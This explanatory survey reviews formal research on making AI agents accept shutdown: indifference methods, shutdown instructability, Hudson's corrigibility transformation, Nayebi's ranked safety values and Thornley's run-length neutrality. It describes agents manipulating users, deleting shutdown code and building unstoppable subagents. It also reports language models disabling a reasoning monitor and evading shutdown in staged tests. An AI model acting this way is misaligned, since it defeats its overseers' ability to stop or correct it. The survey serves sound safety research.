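The agent first makes a decision $D_1$, which may influence the person. The person then makes a request $H$, which is 0 if they ask for shutdown and 1 if they let the agent continue. The agent then chooses its response, $D_2$. The variable $S$ is 0 if the agent and all its subagents have stopped, and $U$ is the value of the outcome to the person. A policy is beneficial if $\mathbb{E}[U] \ge 0$, where 0 is a neutral result.

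Soares and colleagues left the person's utility out of their model. Carey and Everitt include it and let it differ from the reward the designer gave the agent. They also model the decision to obey separately from the shutdown itself, so the model covers an agent that tries to stop but has already built subagents that won't. For a long interaction, they treat each moment as a separate shutdown problem, where $D_2$ is the current decision and $D_1$ stands for everything the agent did before.

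The main example is a chatbot that earns reward for the time people spend talking to it. Half of its users gain 1 unit from the conversation and half lose 1 unit, while ending the conversation is worth 0. If the chatbot manipulates its users, they ask for the opposite of what they want.

| What the chatbot does | User who benefits from talking | User who doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user alone and obeys | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
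| Keeps talking whatever the user asks | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Manipulates the user and obeys | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Manipulates the user and does the opposite of what they ask | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A policy is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- It is obedient, which means that the agent and its subagents always stop when the person asks: $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$. Because the request is imposed, this includes requests that the person would never really make.
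- It ensures vigilance. Let $x$ be everything the person knows when making the request, and $U_{S=0}$ the utility if the agent stops. The person must ask for shutdown whenever $\mathbb{E}[U \mid x] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid x]$. They may also ask at other times.
- It is cautious, which means that stopping does no harm on average: $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$.

Without the third condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the furnace agent lets every other source of heat in the town fall into disrepair. Running the furnace then loses 20 units, but stopping it would lose 50. A vigilant person would let it run, so even an obedient agent would receive no order to stop.

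Together, the three conditions guarantee that the policy is beneficial. Carey and Everitt prove this by dividing the situations the person might face into two kinds:

1. If stopping would be better, a vigilant person asks for it and an obedient agent stops. The expected result is therefore the same as from stopping, $\mathbb{E}[U \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid x]$.
2. If stopping would not be better, the expected result is at least as good as from stopping, $\mathbb{E}[U \mid x] \ge \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid x]$.

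Averaging over all these situations gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$$

where the last step is the condition of caution.

A person can be vigilant without being well informed. Suppose a furnace earns 10 units on a normal day but overheats one day in five and does 100 units of damage, and stopping it is worth 0. With a working temperature display, people stop it only on the bad days and gain 8 units a day on average. If the agent switches the display off, letting the furnace run is worth −12 units a day on average, so vigilant people always stop it and gain 0 instead of 8. The guarantee holds in both cases. If people trust the agent and let the furnace run, they are no longer vigilant, and they lose 12 units a day on average.

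Vigilance therefore concerns the link between what is going wrong and what people ask for. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of Thornley's theorems makes a similar point about agents that keep the probability of a button press constant. If such an agent has hidden the button and everybody is unhappy, people would want it to act as though someone had certainly pressed the button, rather than keep to the original probability. A helpful AI with the same restriction might have to spread fear about AI while improving people's lives, to keep a press as likely as before.

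Shutdown instructability covers most of what Soares and colleagues wanted from a corrigible agent. An obedient agent must keep the path from the request to the shutdown working, and must be able to stop its subagents. But the definition doesn't forbid all manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. The person is still better off letting it continue, so the agent can meet the definition. It could even manipulate people into being vigilant, if it did enough good to make up for this. The definition concerns the agent's behavior, not its intentions, which makes it easier to test. It also applies only to a particular agent and person together, since the same agent might not meet it with someone less attentive.

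### Stopping without waiting for a request

The chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask gets the same average result as the honest one, because it has worked out what each user wants and stops when it should. Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown aligned" if it stops whenever stopping would be better, whether or not anyone asks. A cautious policy with this property is also beneficial, by almost the same proof. The practical advantage of shutdown alignment is that nobody has to watch the agent all the time.

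The disadvantage appears when people change their behavior, for example, if the chatbot's users recognize the manipulation and start asking for what they really want. The chatbot still does the opposite of what they ask, so it talks only to the people who asked it to stop, and the average result falls from 0.5 to −0.5.

Alex Turner had proposed a test for this in 2020, called non-obstruction. An agent passes if it would still do at least as well as shutting down under different human values and requests. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy passes for every change in values and requests that leaves the person vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. This supports Turner's suggestion that non-obstruction is a reason for wanting corrigible agents. An agent can pass without being cautious, because one that has made itself indispensable does better than shutting down.

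The proof also shows why almost meeting the conditions isn't enough. If the person fails to be vigilant one time in a million, that lapse loses a billion units under some possible utility function. The average loss is then 1,000 units, and the person would have done better to shut the agent down.

Carey and Everitt prove that some agents can be shutdown aligned only by listening to people. This is true of an agent that is cautious, doesn't always shut down, fully controls whether it shuts down, and can't rule out that stopping is better whenever the person might ask for it or might wrongly fail to ask. Such an agent must keep the person vigilant and obey every request that actually occurs. Carey and Everitt call this weak shutdown instructability, because the agent might still ignore a request it was certain would never come.

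### What the indifference designs have to assume

Carey and Everitt next ask when the two indifference designs would meet these conditions. In both cases they use a shutdown utility that subtracts a penalty $k$ if the agent fails to stop, and they show that some value of $k$ works if certain other things are true. (These results are their Propositions 16 and 17.)

| | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
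|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | The person stays vigilant after every first decision that is best for the agent's normal utility when nobody asks for shutdown | The person stays vigilant under every optimal policy, once $k$ is large enough |
| Ability to stop | Every such first decision leaves the agent some way to obey later | At least one obedient policy exists |
| Chance of a request | Shutdown and continuing are both possible requests under every policy | No assumption |
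| Caution | Every policy is cautious | Every optimal policy is cautious, once $k$ is large enough |
| What follows | The agent obeys requests that actually occur | The agent obeys any request |

The second row shows why only causal indifference discourages building subagents that nobody can stop. Suppose the furnace agent can build either a helper that obeys stop requests, which gives a normal utility of 9.99 units, or one that ignores them, which gives 10 units. A utility-indifferent agent builds the second helper no matter how large $k$ is, for the same reason that it deletes its shutdown code. Proposition 16 has to assume that this never happens.

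Under causal indifference, the agent takes the penalty into account when it chooses a helper. The helper that ignores requests scores $10 - k$ and the obedient one 9.99, so any penalty above 0.01 is enough. Rarer failures require a larger penalty. A helper that fails to stop only once in a hundred requests scores $10 - 0.01k$, so the penalty must be more than 1. The general proof doesn't consider how close the alternatives' scores are. It requires a penalty of more than twice the highest normal utility divided by the chance of failing to stop, which is more than 2,000 units here.

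Carey and Everitt call the condition in the first row a bridging assumption. Both designs make the agent indifferent to the request, and both propositions depend on the assumption that an indifferent agent will leave the person vigilant. Neither objective ensures this, since an agent can reduce people's vigilance as a side effect.

### When an indifferent agent silences a request

In an appendix, Carey and Everitt give an example where the assumption fails for both designs. Half the time, a person wants the agent to continue, which is worth 1 unit to them. The rest of the time, they want it to stop, and continuing is worth −3. Stopping is worth 0. If the agent leaves the person alone, they ask for shutdown exactly when they want it. If the agent manipulates them, they fail to ask half the times they want it to stop.

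The agent obeys every request it receives. When nobody asks it to stop, it earns 1 unit for continuing, plus a small amount $\gamma$ if it manipulated the person.

| | Wants it to continue (0.5) | Wants it to stop and would ask even if manipulated (0.25) | Wants it to stop but wouldn't ask if manipulated (0.25) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves the person alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent manipulates the person | 1 | 0 | −3 | −0.25 |

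Utility indifference counts only the case where nobody asks for shutdown, in which manipulation scores $1 + \gamma$ and leaving the person alone scores 1. Causal indifference also counts the case where the request is imposed, but the agent stops in that case whatever it did before, so manipulation still scores $\gamma$ more. Both agents therefore manipulate the person, even if $\gamma$ is only 0.01. The person would have been better off if the agents had shut down at once.

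Neither agent gains from the missing requests. The extra $\gamma$ could be the effort that the furnace agent saves by turning off the temperature display. If manipulation lowered the agent's score by even a hundredth of a unit, neither agent would manipulate the person. Carey had found the same sensitivity to trivial gains and losses in his example of a detour around the button.

The formulas in the paper don't match its description of this example. In the printed formulas, a person who wants shutdown always asks for it, even when the agent manipulates them, and continuing is worth −1 to someone who wants it. Swapping "and" with "or" in the rule for the request, and the 3 with the 4 in the person's utility, makes the formulas match both the description and the stated average of −0.25. The payoffs above include this correction. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*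 (2024), repeats the formulas unchanged.

### Learning what the person wants

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning looks like a more direct way to protect vigilance, because the agent has a reason to find out what the person wants. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent is shutdown aligned if:

- it can work out the person's values from what it observes;
- its decision settles whether it shuts down;
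- the person never asks for shutdown when continuing would be better;
- it knows everything the person knew when making the request, apart from the values themselves.

These assumptions are strong. The third fails if a person sometimes asks for the wrong thing, and an agent may then have reason to overrule them. A second example in the appendix shows that a mistaken prior can also lead the agent to misinterpret people.

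In that example, a person is equally likely to want any of three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Action 0 is shutting down and is worth 0. Actions 1 and 2 are each worth 1 if the person wants that action and −1 if they don't. The agent can earn a bonus for the person by manipulating them, but this distorts what they ask for. One kind of person then asks for the action numbered one higher than the one they want, with 2 wrapping around to 0. Another kind asks for the action numbered one lower, with 0 wrapping around to 2. An agent that knows which kind of person it is dealing with can work out what they want.

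Suppose the bonus is 0.1 whenever the agent doesn't shut down, and the agent is 99% sure that it is dealing with the first kind of person.

| | Person names the next number up | Person names the next number down |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks honestly and does as it is told | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Agent manipulates the person and decodes the answer as the first kind | 0.73 | −0.60 |

By the agent's own estimate, manipulation is worth about 0.72, so it manipulates. If the person turns out to be the second kind, the agent does the wrong thing every time, and the person would have been better off without it. Honesty and obedience give 0.67 with either kind. (The bonus in the paper is 1 unit, which exactly cancels the loss from a wrong action. The result would then be 0, and not the −2/3 that the paper states.)

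The designer might try to catch such mistakes by testing the agent's model of the person. Carey discusses one such test, which Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017. For a trial period, the agent does whatever the person tells it and checks how well its model predicts their orders. If the predictions are poor, it obeys the person from then on; otherwise, it starts acting on its own judgement.

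Carey describes an agent that passes this test despite having a serious fault. Its model of the world treats two different actions as one, and whenever the agent chooses that action itself, it performs the worse version. The person always chooses the better version. Each time, the agent sees the person choose the action it expected, so it concludes that its model is perfect, and after the trial period it performs the worse version for good. If the better version was shutting down, the agent will never shut down again. Carey argues that to rule out such faults, an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that nobody can carry out the calculations this would require.

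### Putting the conditions into the objective

Carey and Everitt propose a fourth algorithm, which makes the conditions part of the agent's task. The agent maximises any reward $R$ the designer likes, but may choose only among policies that meet all three:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}^\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} P^\pi(\text{the person is vigilant}) = 1\\ P^\pi(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1\\ \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}] \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

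If any policy meets the conditions, the algorithm finds one that is shutdown instructable. The proof is one line because the conditions are the definition of shutdown instructability. In the example where the indifferent agents suppress a request, manipulation leaves the person without vigilance a quarter of the time, so the constraint rules out manipulation however large $\gamma$ is.

Two of the three constraints are difficult to check because they refer to $U$. A designer cannot tell whether a person is vigilant without knowing when stopping would be better for them, or whether a policy is cautious without knowing what stopping would be worth to them. Carey and Everitt concede that a designer who had the person's utility function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions. They also point out that a corrigible agent was supposed to accept correction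 when its utility function was wrong.

An error in $U$ can disable the constraint where people need it. Suppose the designer wrongly believes that everybody in the example benefits when the agent continues. By that standard, nobody ever needs to ask for shutdown, so the person counts as vigilant whatever they do. The algorithm then permits the manipulation, and the person loses a quarter of a unit on average, as they did with the indifferent agents.

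Carey and Everitt hope that designers can get close to vigilance and caution without knowing $U$. Other AI systems could debate the merits of an agent's plan in front of the person, or designers could train the agent to explain what its plan would lead to. Indifference methods could remove the agent's incentive to lie about those consequences, and tools for inspecting its internal workings could help detect lies. For caution, designers could favour actions with small or reversible effects, which usually leave the agent safe to stop. The guarantee of non-obstruction requires vigilance with probability 1, so how close designers need to get remains an open question.

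Obedience requires a definition of shutting down, though it doesn't depend on anyone's values. Soares and colleagues had already found shutdown hard to define. Carey and Everitt suggest that an agent that shuts down should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to people. They add that researchers had given the problem of defining shutdown only limited attention.

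## Objectives that give oversight its own value, 2024–2026

An indifferent agent will delete its shutdown code, or leave its supervisors uninformed, to gain a hundredth of a unit. Holtman addressed this in the car factory with a large penalty, while Carey and Everitt proposed constraints that designers may be unable to check. Since 2024, researchers have tried rewarding agents for accepting changes, giving the off switch priority over the task, and training agents to have no preference about how long they run.

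### Refusing in the score, accepting in practice

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, converts almost any goal into one that accepts updates. An update is a change to the agent's goal that people send through a channel the designers have designated, and shutdown counts as one. The conversion has three steps:

1. The agent gets the ability to refuse any update at no cost. It then has no reason to pay for other ways of preventing updates.
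2. The agent predicts how well each action would serve the original goal if it refused all updates. It earns this predicted amount whether it really refuses or accepts.
3. The agent earns a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting.

The reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is therefore

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta\,[i = 1]$$

where $i$ is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them. $Q_G(s, a_0)$ is the total reward the agent expects under its original goal $G$ if it takes the action and refuses. The agent receives $R_C$ as soon as it has chosen, before it acts, and gives later rewards no weight.

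Suppose again that a task is worth 10 units, that someone will ask for shutdown with probability 0.2, and that disabling the shutdown channel loses 1 unit. With a bonus of 0.5, the four options compare as follows:

| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the channel alone and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the channel alone and accept | 8 | 10.5 |
| Disable the channel and refuse | 9 | 9 |
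| Disable the channel and accept | 9 | 9.5 |

The transformed agent leaves the channel alone and accepts requests. It earns the bonus for being willing to accept a request, even if none comes, so it gains nothing by provoking one. Like MONA, the method rewards only the current step, but the estimate of future value comes from the agent rather than an overseer, so the agent can follow a good plan that no overseer would understand.

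Hudson calls a goal corrigible if a guarantee that the goal would survive updates never changes which actions are best. Hudson proves that the transformed agent does as well on the original goal as the untransformed one until the first request arrives, and that no other corrigible goal does better. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has, and that the rest of the world treats the two agents alike.

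### Where the transformed agent still fails

A further theorem is that people can interrupt the transformed agent in the middle of an action, and that the possibility of interruption never changes which actions it prefers. This is a defect in the furnace agent. Plan A scores $10 + \delta$ and plan B scores $9 + \delta$, so the agent runs the furnace hard, accepts the emergency stop and cracks the lining.

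Hudson suggests that the original goal can cover both harm from shutdown and keeping people informed. But a penalty for a cracked lining would change nothing here, because the lining stays intact if the agent refuses to stop, and the agent is scored as if it refuses. The designers would have to penalise running the furnace hard, and they would think to do that only if they foresaw the damage.

The agent also has no reason to look after the channel. It would skip a test of the wiring to save a tenth of a unit, and delete its shutdown code to gain a hundredth. Hudson warns that designers must ensure that disrupting the channel leaves the agent at least slightly worse off, and that an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect. The paper recommends adding incentives for cautious behaviour.

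The agent bets better than agents of the older designs, but it still makes some bad bets. Its prediction allows for people sending a request, and assumes only that the request has no effect. When someone is about to press the button, the agent would therefore correctly pay only 1 cent for the coupon that pays a dollar if nobody presses. But it would pay almost a dollar for a coupon that pays a dollar if the agent is still running tomorrow.

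The prediction also includes what people would do after a refusal. If they would cut the power, the furnace agent expects 2 units, or 9 if it first bolts the door to the power switch. It therefore bolts the door and then accepts the request, just as an agent with causal indifference might. Hudson's method assumes that the agent loses nothing by refusing, but with a working backstop it loses a lot. The designers could designate the power switch as a channel too, but the agent would then need a way to refuse a power cut without loss, which would make the power cut a poor backstop.

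For subagents, Hudson adds a penalty to the original goal for any action that creates an agent without a corrigible goal. The penalty is larger than the difference between the best and worst results the agent could expect. The agent also predicts results as if it could refuse updates sent to its subagents, so it values an obedient helper as much as it would if nobody could change that helper. The furnace agent would now build the obedient helper, even if the other one earned a hundredth of a unit more. However, Hudson assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents, and a helper created in an unlisted way escapes the penalty. As a short-term approximation, Hudson suggests listing any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

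### Shutdown tiles and unripe fruit

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in two grid worlds. In the first, an agent earns 32 units for reaching a target, but has to cross two tiles that each shut it down with probability 0.9. The agent can refuse a shutdown only from the tile that represents a designated channel. Each tile has a button that disables it. The agent is meant to disable only the undesignated tile and accept a shutdown from the designated one.

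Over 64 training runs for each design, with both tiles active at the start, the final agents behaved as follows:

| Agent | Disabled the designated tile | Refused a shutdown | Accepted a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11% | 78% | 6% |
| Earns 2 units for accepting a shutdown | 11% | 78% | 6% |
| Earns 128 units for accepting a shutdown | 11% | 75% | 9% |
| Unable to refuse | 62% | 0% | 0% |
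| Transformed goal | 3% | 0% | 89% |

The transformed agent did almost as well as possible, since the tile works only 90% of the time. The agent that couldn't refuse usually took the detour to the button, much like Carey's faulty agent in his decision trees.

The comparison with the large bonus is less informative. An agent that can earn 128 units by shutting down should not refuse shutdown to earn 32. Its best policy is to keep stepping back onto the tile until a shutdown comes, but Hudson reports that no agent learned to do this. All the networks started with 512 practice episodes in which they refused every shutdown, and the next 1,024 episodes were evidently too few for the network trained with the large bonus to learn its best policy.

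In the second grid world, an agent earns 1 unit for any fruit. If it picks an unripe fruit that someone is supervising, it usually receives an update that makes it pick only ripe fruit. The ordinary agent refused nearly all updates. An agent that couldn't refuse avoided supervised fruit, so it picked fewer ripe fruits. The transformed agent picked fruit regardless of supervision and accepted the updates. In the grids with the least fruit, the acceptance rate was 95% for the transformed agent, 74% for an agent with a large bonus and 64% for the agent that couldn't refuse.

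A third experiment tested language models without training them. Hudson gave Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo 64 programming problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating, and told them to cheat. A monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it detected cheating. When the stated goal was to pass without getting caught, the models used an available command to disable the monitor in 73% of cases and tried to disguise their reasoning in 17%. Hudson then told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, without disabling it. They disabled it in 1% of cases and tried to disguise their reasoning in 0.1%, while cheating about as often as before.

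That prompt tells the models not to disable the monitor, so the drop may show only that they follow instructions. Hudson expects training on the transformed goal to have a more robust effect, but leaves testing this to further experiments.

### Safety ranked above the task

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the off switch in the objective as something of value in itself. This workshop paper of January 2026 is a short version of a paper from 2025 that contains the proofs. It divides the agent's utility into five parts:

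| Part | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1. Deference | 1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval; −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down |
| 2. Switch access | Minus any change in the expected working of the off switch, compared with doing nothing |
| 3. Truthfulness | 1 if everything the agent tells people is true; −1 otherwise |
| 4. Caution | Minus the average change in a set of other measures, compared with doing nothing |
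| 5. Task | The value of the outcome, between $-B$ and $B$ |

The agent maximises the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, with $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \alpha_3 > \alpha_4 > \alpha_5 > 0$ and three minimum gaps between the weights:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

Here $|c_{\min}|$ is in effect the smallest side effect that the fourth part must prevent. The furnace's outcomes range from −100 to 10 units, so $B$ must be at least 100. If $B$ is 100 and $|c_{\min}|$ is 0.1, the weights 3103, 2003, 2002, 2001 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. With these weights, the agent would gain 0.01 units by deleting the shutdown code and lose at least 2003, so it keeps the code.

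Because this objective gives the agent a separate reason to obey, it doesn't have to cancel or ignore the consequences of a shutdown. The task part includes the value of the outcome after a shutdown, weighted by its real probability. Plan A is therefore worth −12 and plan B 9, so the agent chooses plan B. It also has no reason to accept a bet on its own shutdown at bad odds.

This takes up people's time, because the agent must ask for approval before every action. The ranking is also only approximate. With the weights above, a change that made the switch fail one time in a million would lose about 0.002 units under the second part, so the agent would propose it to gain 0.01. Nayebi suggests rounding small side effects up to a fixed minimum in the fourth part, and designers could do the same in the second part.

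*Corrigibility* asked for an agent that tends to repair broken safety measures, but the second part of the objective discourages such repairs. It penalises any change to the switch compared with doing nothing, which deters the agent from improving the switch as well as from damaging it. If the wire is about to corrode through, doing nothing leads to a broken switch, so the penalty is zero for letting it break and up to 2003 units for repairing it.

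The agent also does not have to keep its supervisors informed. It receives the maximum score for truthfulness if it says nothing, because it has made no false statements. Nayebi proves that people are on average at least as well off as under a neutral outcome, but assumes vigilance and caution, two conditions taken from Carey and Everitt.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates obedience from the task differently. It represents each act as a pair of a shutdown decision and a task, and requires that preferences over one not depend on preferences over the other. The furnace owners' preferences can't be separated this way, because they prefer plan A if the furnace will run undisturbed and plan B if somebody will stop it.

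### How far the guarantees reach

Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. If the agent's learned utilities are slightly wrong or its planning is imperfect, the probability of a violation grows at most in proportion to the error.

The theorem for many rounds is much more restrictive than it looks. It requires three safety margins to be larger than

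$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one round later. One of those margins is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, while the sum in brackets is always larger than $4\alpha_4$. Both can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. As the workshop paper states it, then, the theorem covers only agents that value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now.

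The bound on the probability of a violation also grows by a factor of roughly nine or more with each extra round. For ten rounds, it is more than 400 million times its value for one round. The bound would be useful for a long deployment only if the agent's errors were almost zero.

In Nayebi's framework, each subagent inherits the five parts unchanged. If an attacker alters an agent's values, no general procedure can determine whether the agent will ever misbehave, though an auditor can check a limited number of steps. Nayebi reports no experiments and says the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

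### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's proposal aims to remove the agent's reason to resist shutdown without compensating it. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) recommend training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in a run, and shutdown ends it. An agent with these preferences prefers ten coins to nine in runs of equal length, but has no preference between a short run and a long one, whatever each contains.

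Lacking a preference in this sense is different from being indifferent. An agent indifferent between a short run with nine coins and a long run with nine coins would prefer the long run if it contained a tenth. The agent Thornley wants would still lack a preference. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* therefore argues that such an agent will plausibly not spend resources to make one run length more likely than another.

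The same argument applies to using resources for oversight. Testing the stop button's wiring makes a timely shutdown more likely, which shifts probability towards shorter runs. An agent that won't give up anything for such shifts won't give up a tenth of a unit to run the test. The agent also prefers to delete the shutdown code if doing so earns an extra hundredth of a unit in runs of every length, even though deleting it makes long runs more likely.

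In the furnace example, different run lengths favour different plans. Plan A is better by 1 unit in a long run without a stop, while plan B is better by 109 in a run that an emergency stop cuts short. Preferences between runs of equal length don't settle the choice, so the agent needs some way to weigh the lengths against each other. If it uses the real probabilities, it gains by changing them, so it again has a reason to resist shutdown. If it uses fixed weights, it makes bad bets. With equal weights for the two lengths, it would choose plan B, but it would also pay up to 50 cents for the coupon worth 1 cent, as an agent with causal indifference does.

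Hudson raises a related objection to Thornley's 2025 decision procedure, which compares only histories of the same length. An agent using it acts as if it will certainly survive a shutdown command, even when the chance is tiny. Suppose a command to stop works 999 times in 1,000. If the agent can't affect anything in the 999 cases where it stops at once, only the case where the command fails can influence its choice. It therefore plans for that case, which is another example of effective disbelief.

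### Training an agent to choose at random

To produce such agents, Thornley and colleagues designed a reward that shrinks when the agent repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. An agent that can't remember its earlier choices does best by picking a length at random and then collecting as many coins as it can in a run of that length. They measure the two parts of this behaviour separately. If $L$ is the length of a run and $C$ the number of coins, then

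$$\text{Neutrality}(\pi) = -\sum_l P(L=l \mid \pi)\,\log_2 P(L=l \mid \pi)$$

$$\text{Usefulness}(\pi) = \sum_l P(L=l \mid \pi)\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C \mid L=l]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_l^*}[C \mid L=l]}$$

where $\pi_l^*$ is the policy that collects the most coins in a run of length $l$. Neutrality is highest when every length is equally likely. With two lengths, its maximum is 1. In their first experiments, simple agents in small grids learned to score well on both measures.

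Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent can get the maximum usefulness score while missing out on most of what it could have earned. Suppose a grid offers one coin before shutdown, and a button that delays shutdown long enough to collect 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5. Both score 1 for usefulness, because each collects as many coins as possible for the length of its run. The loss has no upper limit, since the button could lead to any number of coins.

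The agent loses those coins because it will not act to delay its own shutdown, as its designers intended. Thorstad's objection has more force where running longer is harmless, as when a robot has to recharge its battery to finish a job. Thorstad adds that the developers acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. For use outside the grid, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes neutrality as unwillingness to give anything up to influence when shutdown happens, rather than as choosing at random whether to continue.

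In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the training to larger networks and to language models. Their agents scored higher on usefulness in new grids than ordinary agents did, by 11% with one standard training algorithm and 17% with another. Usefulness here is the measure that Thorstad criticises, so the higher scores don't mean that the agents collected more coins overall.

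The language models also faced choices unlike those in training, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. In the April 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues reported that training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. According to an update to the paper on 7 October 2026, some of the language-model results were partly due to the order in which the options appeared. The April figures are therefore not a reliable measure of how well the method works.

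The team repeated the experiments by training larger models (Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b), putting the options in random order and letting the models reason before answering. They report that the training still carries over to new contexts. This is more direct evidence than Hudson's prompts provide, because the researchers changed the models themselves. But the models are small by the standards of 2026, and they chose between described options rather than protecting a real off switch.

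### What trained systems have shown

Trained systems have resisted shutdown in staged tests, though none of them had a counterfactual objective. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs.

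Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the models stopped resisting. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, and that behavior on a single harmless task is little evidence of what an AI would do in a catastrophe. He argues that researchers should find out how much AI systems resist shutdown before accepting the loss of performance that comes with designs like Thornley's. His caution about a single study applies equally to the Google DeepMind result.

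The evidence for the failures of counterfactual objectives is weaker:

| Failure | Most realistic evidence so far |
|---|---|
| An agent with an ordinary goal resists shutdown | Language models in staged tests |
| A system changes people or events that it has no incentive to change | Small trained networks, with simulated users or fictional companies |
| An agent neglects equipment that people will need after a button press | An exact planner in Holtman's simulated factory |
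| An agent ignores the harm that a stop would cause | Proofs and worked examples |
| An agent accepts bad bets on its own shutdown | Proofs and worked examples |

Hudson's trained agents could not have shown the last three failures, because their grids contain no equipment that needs upkeep, no damage from a sudden stop and no bets.
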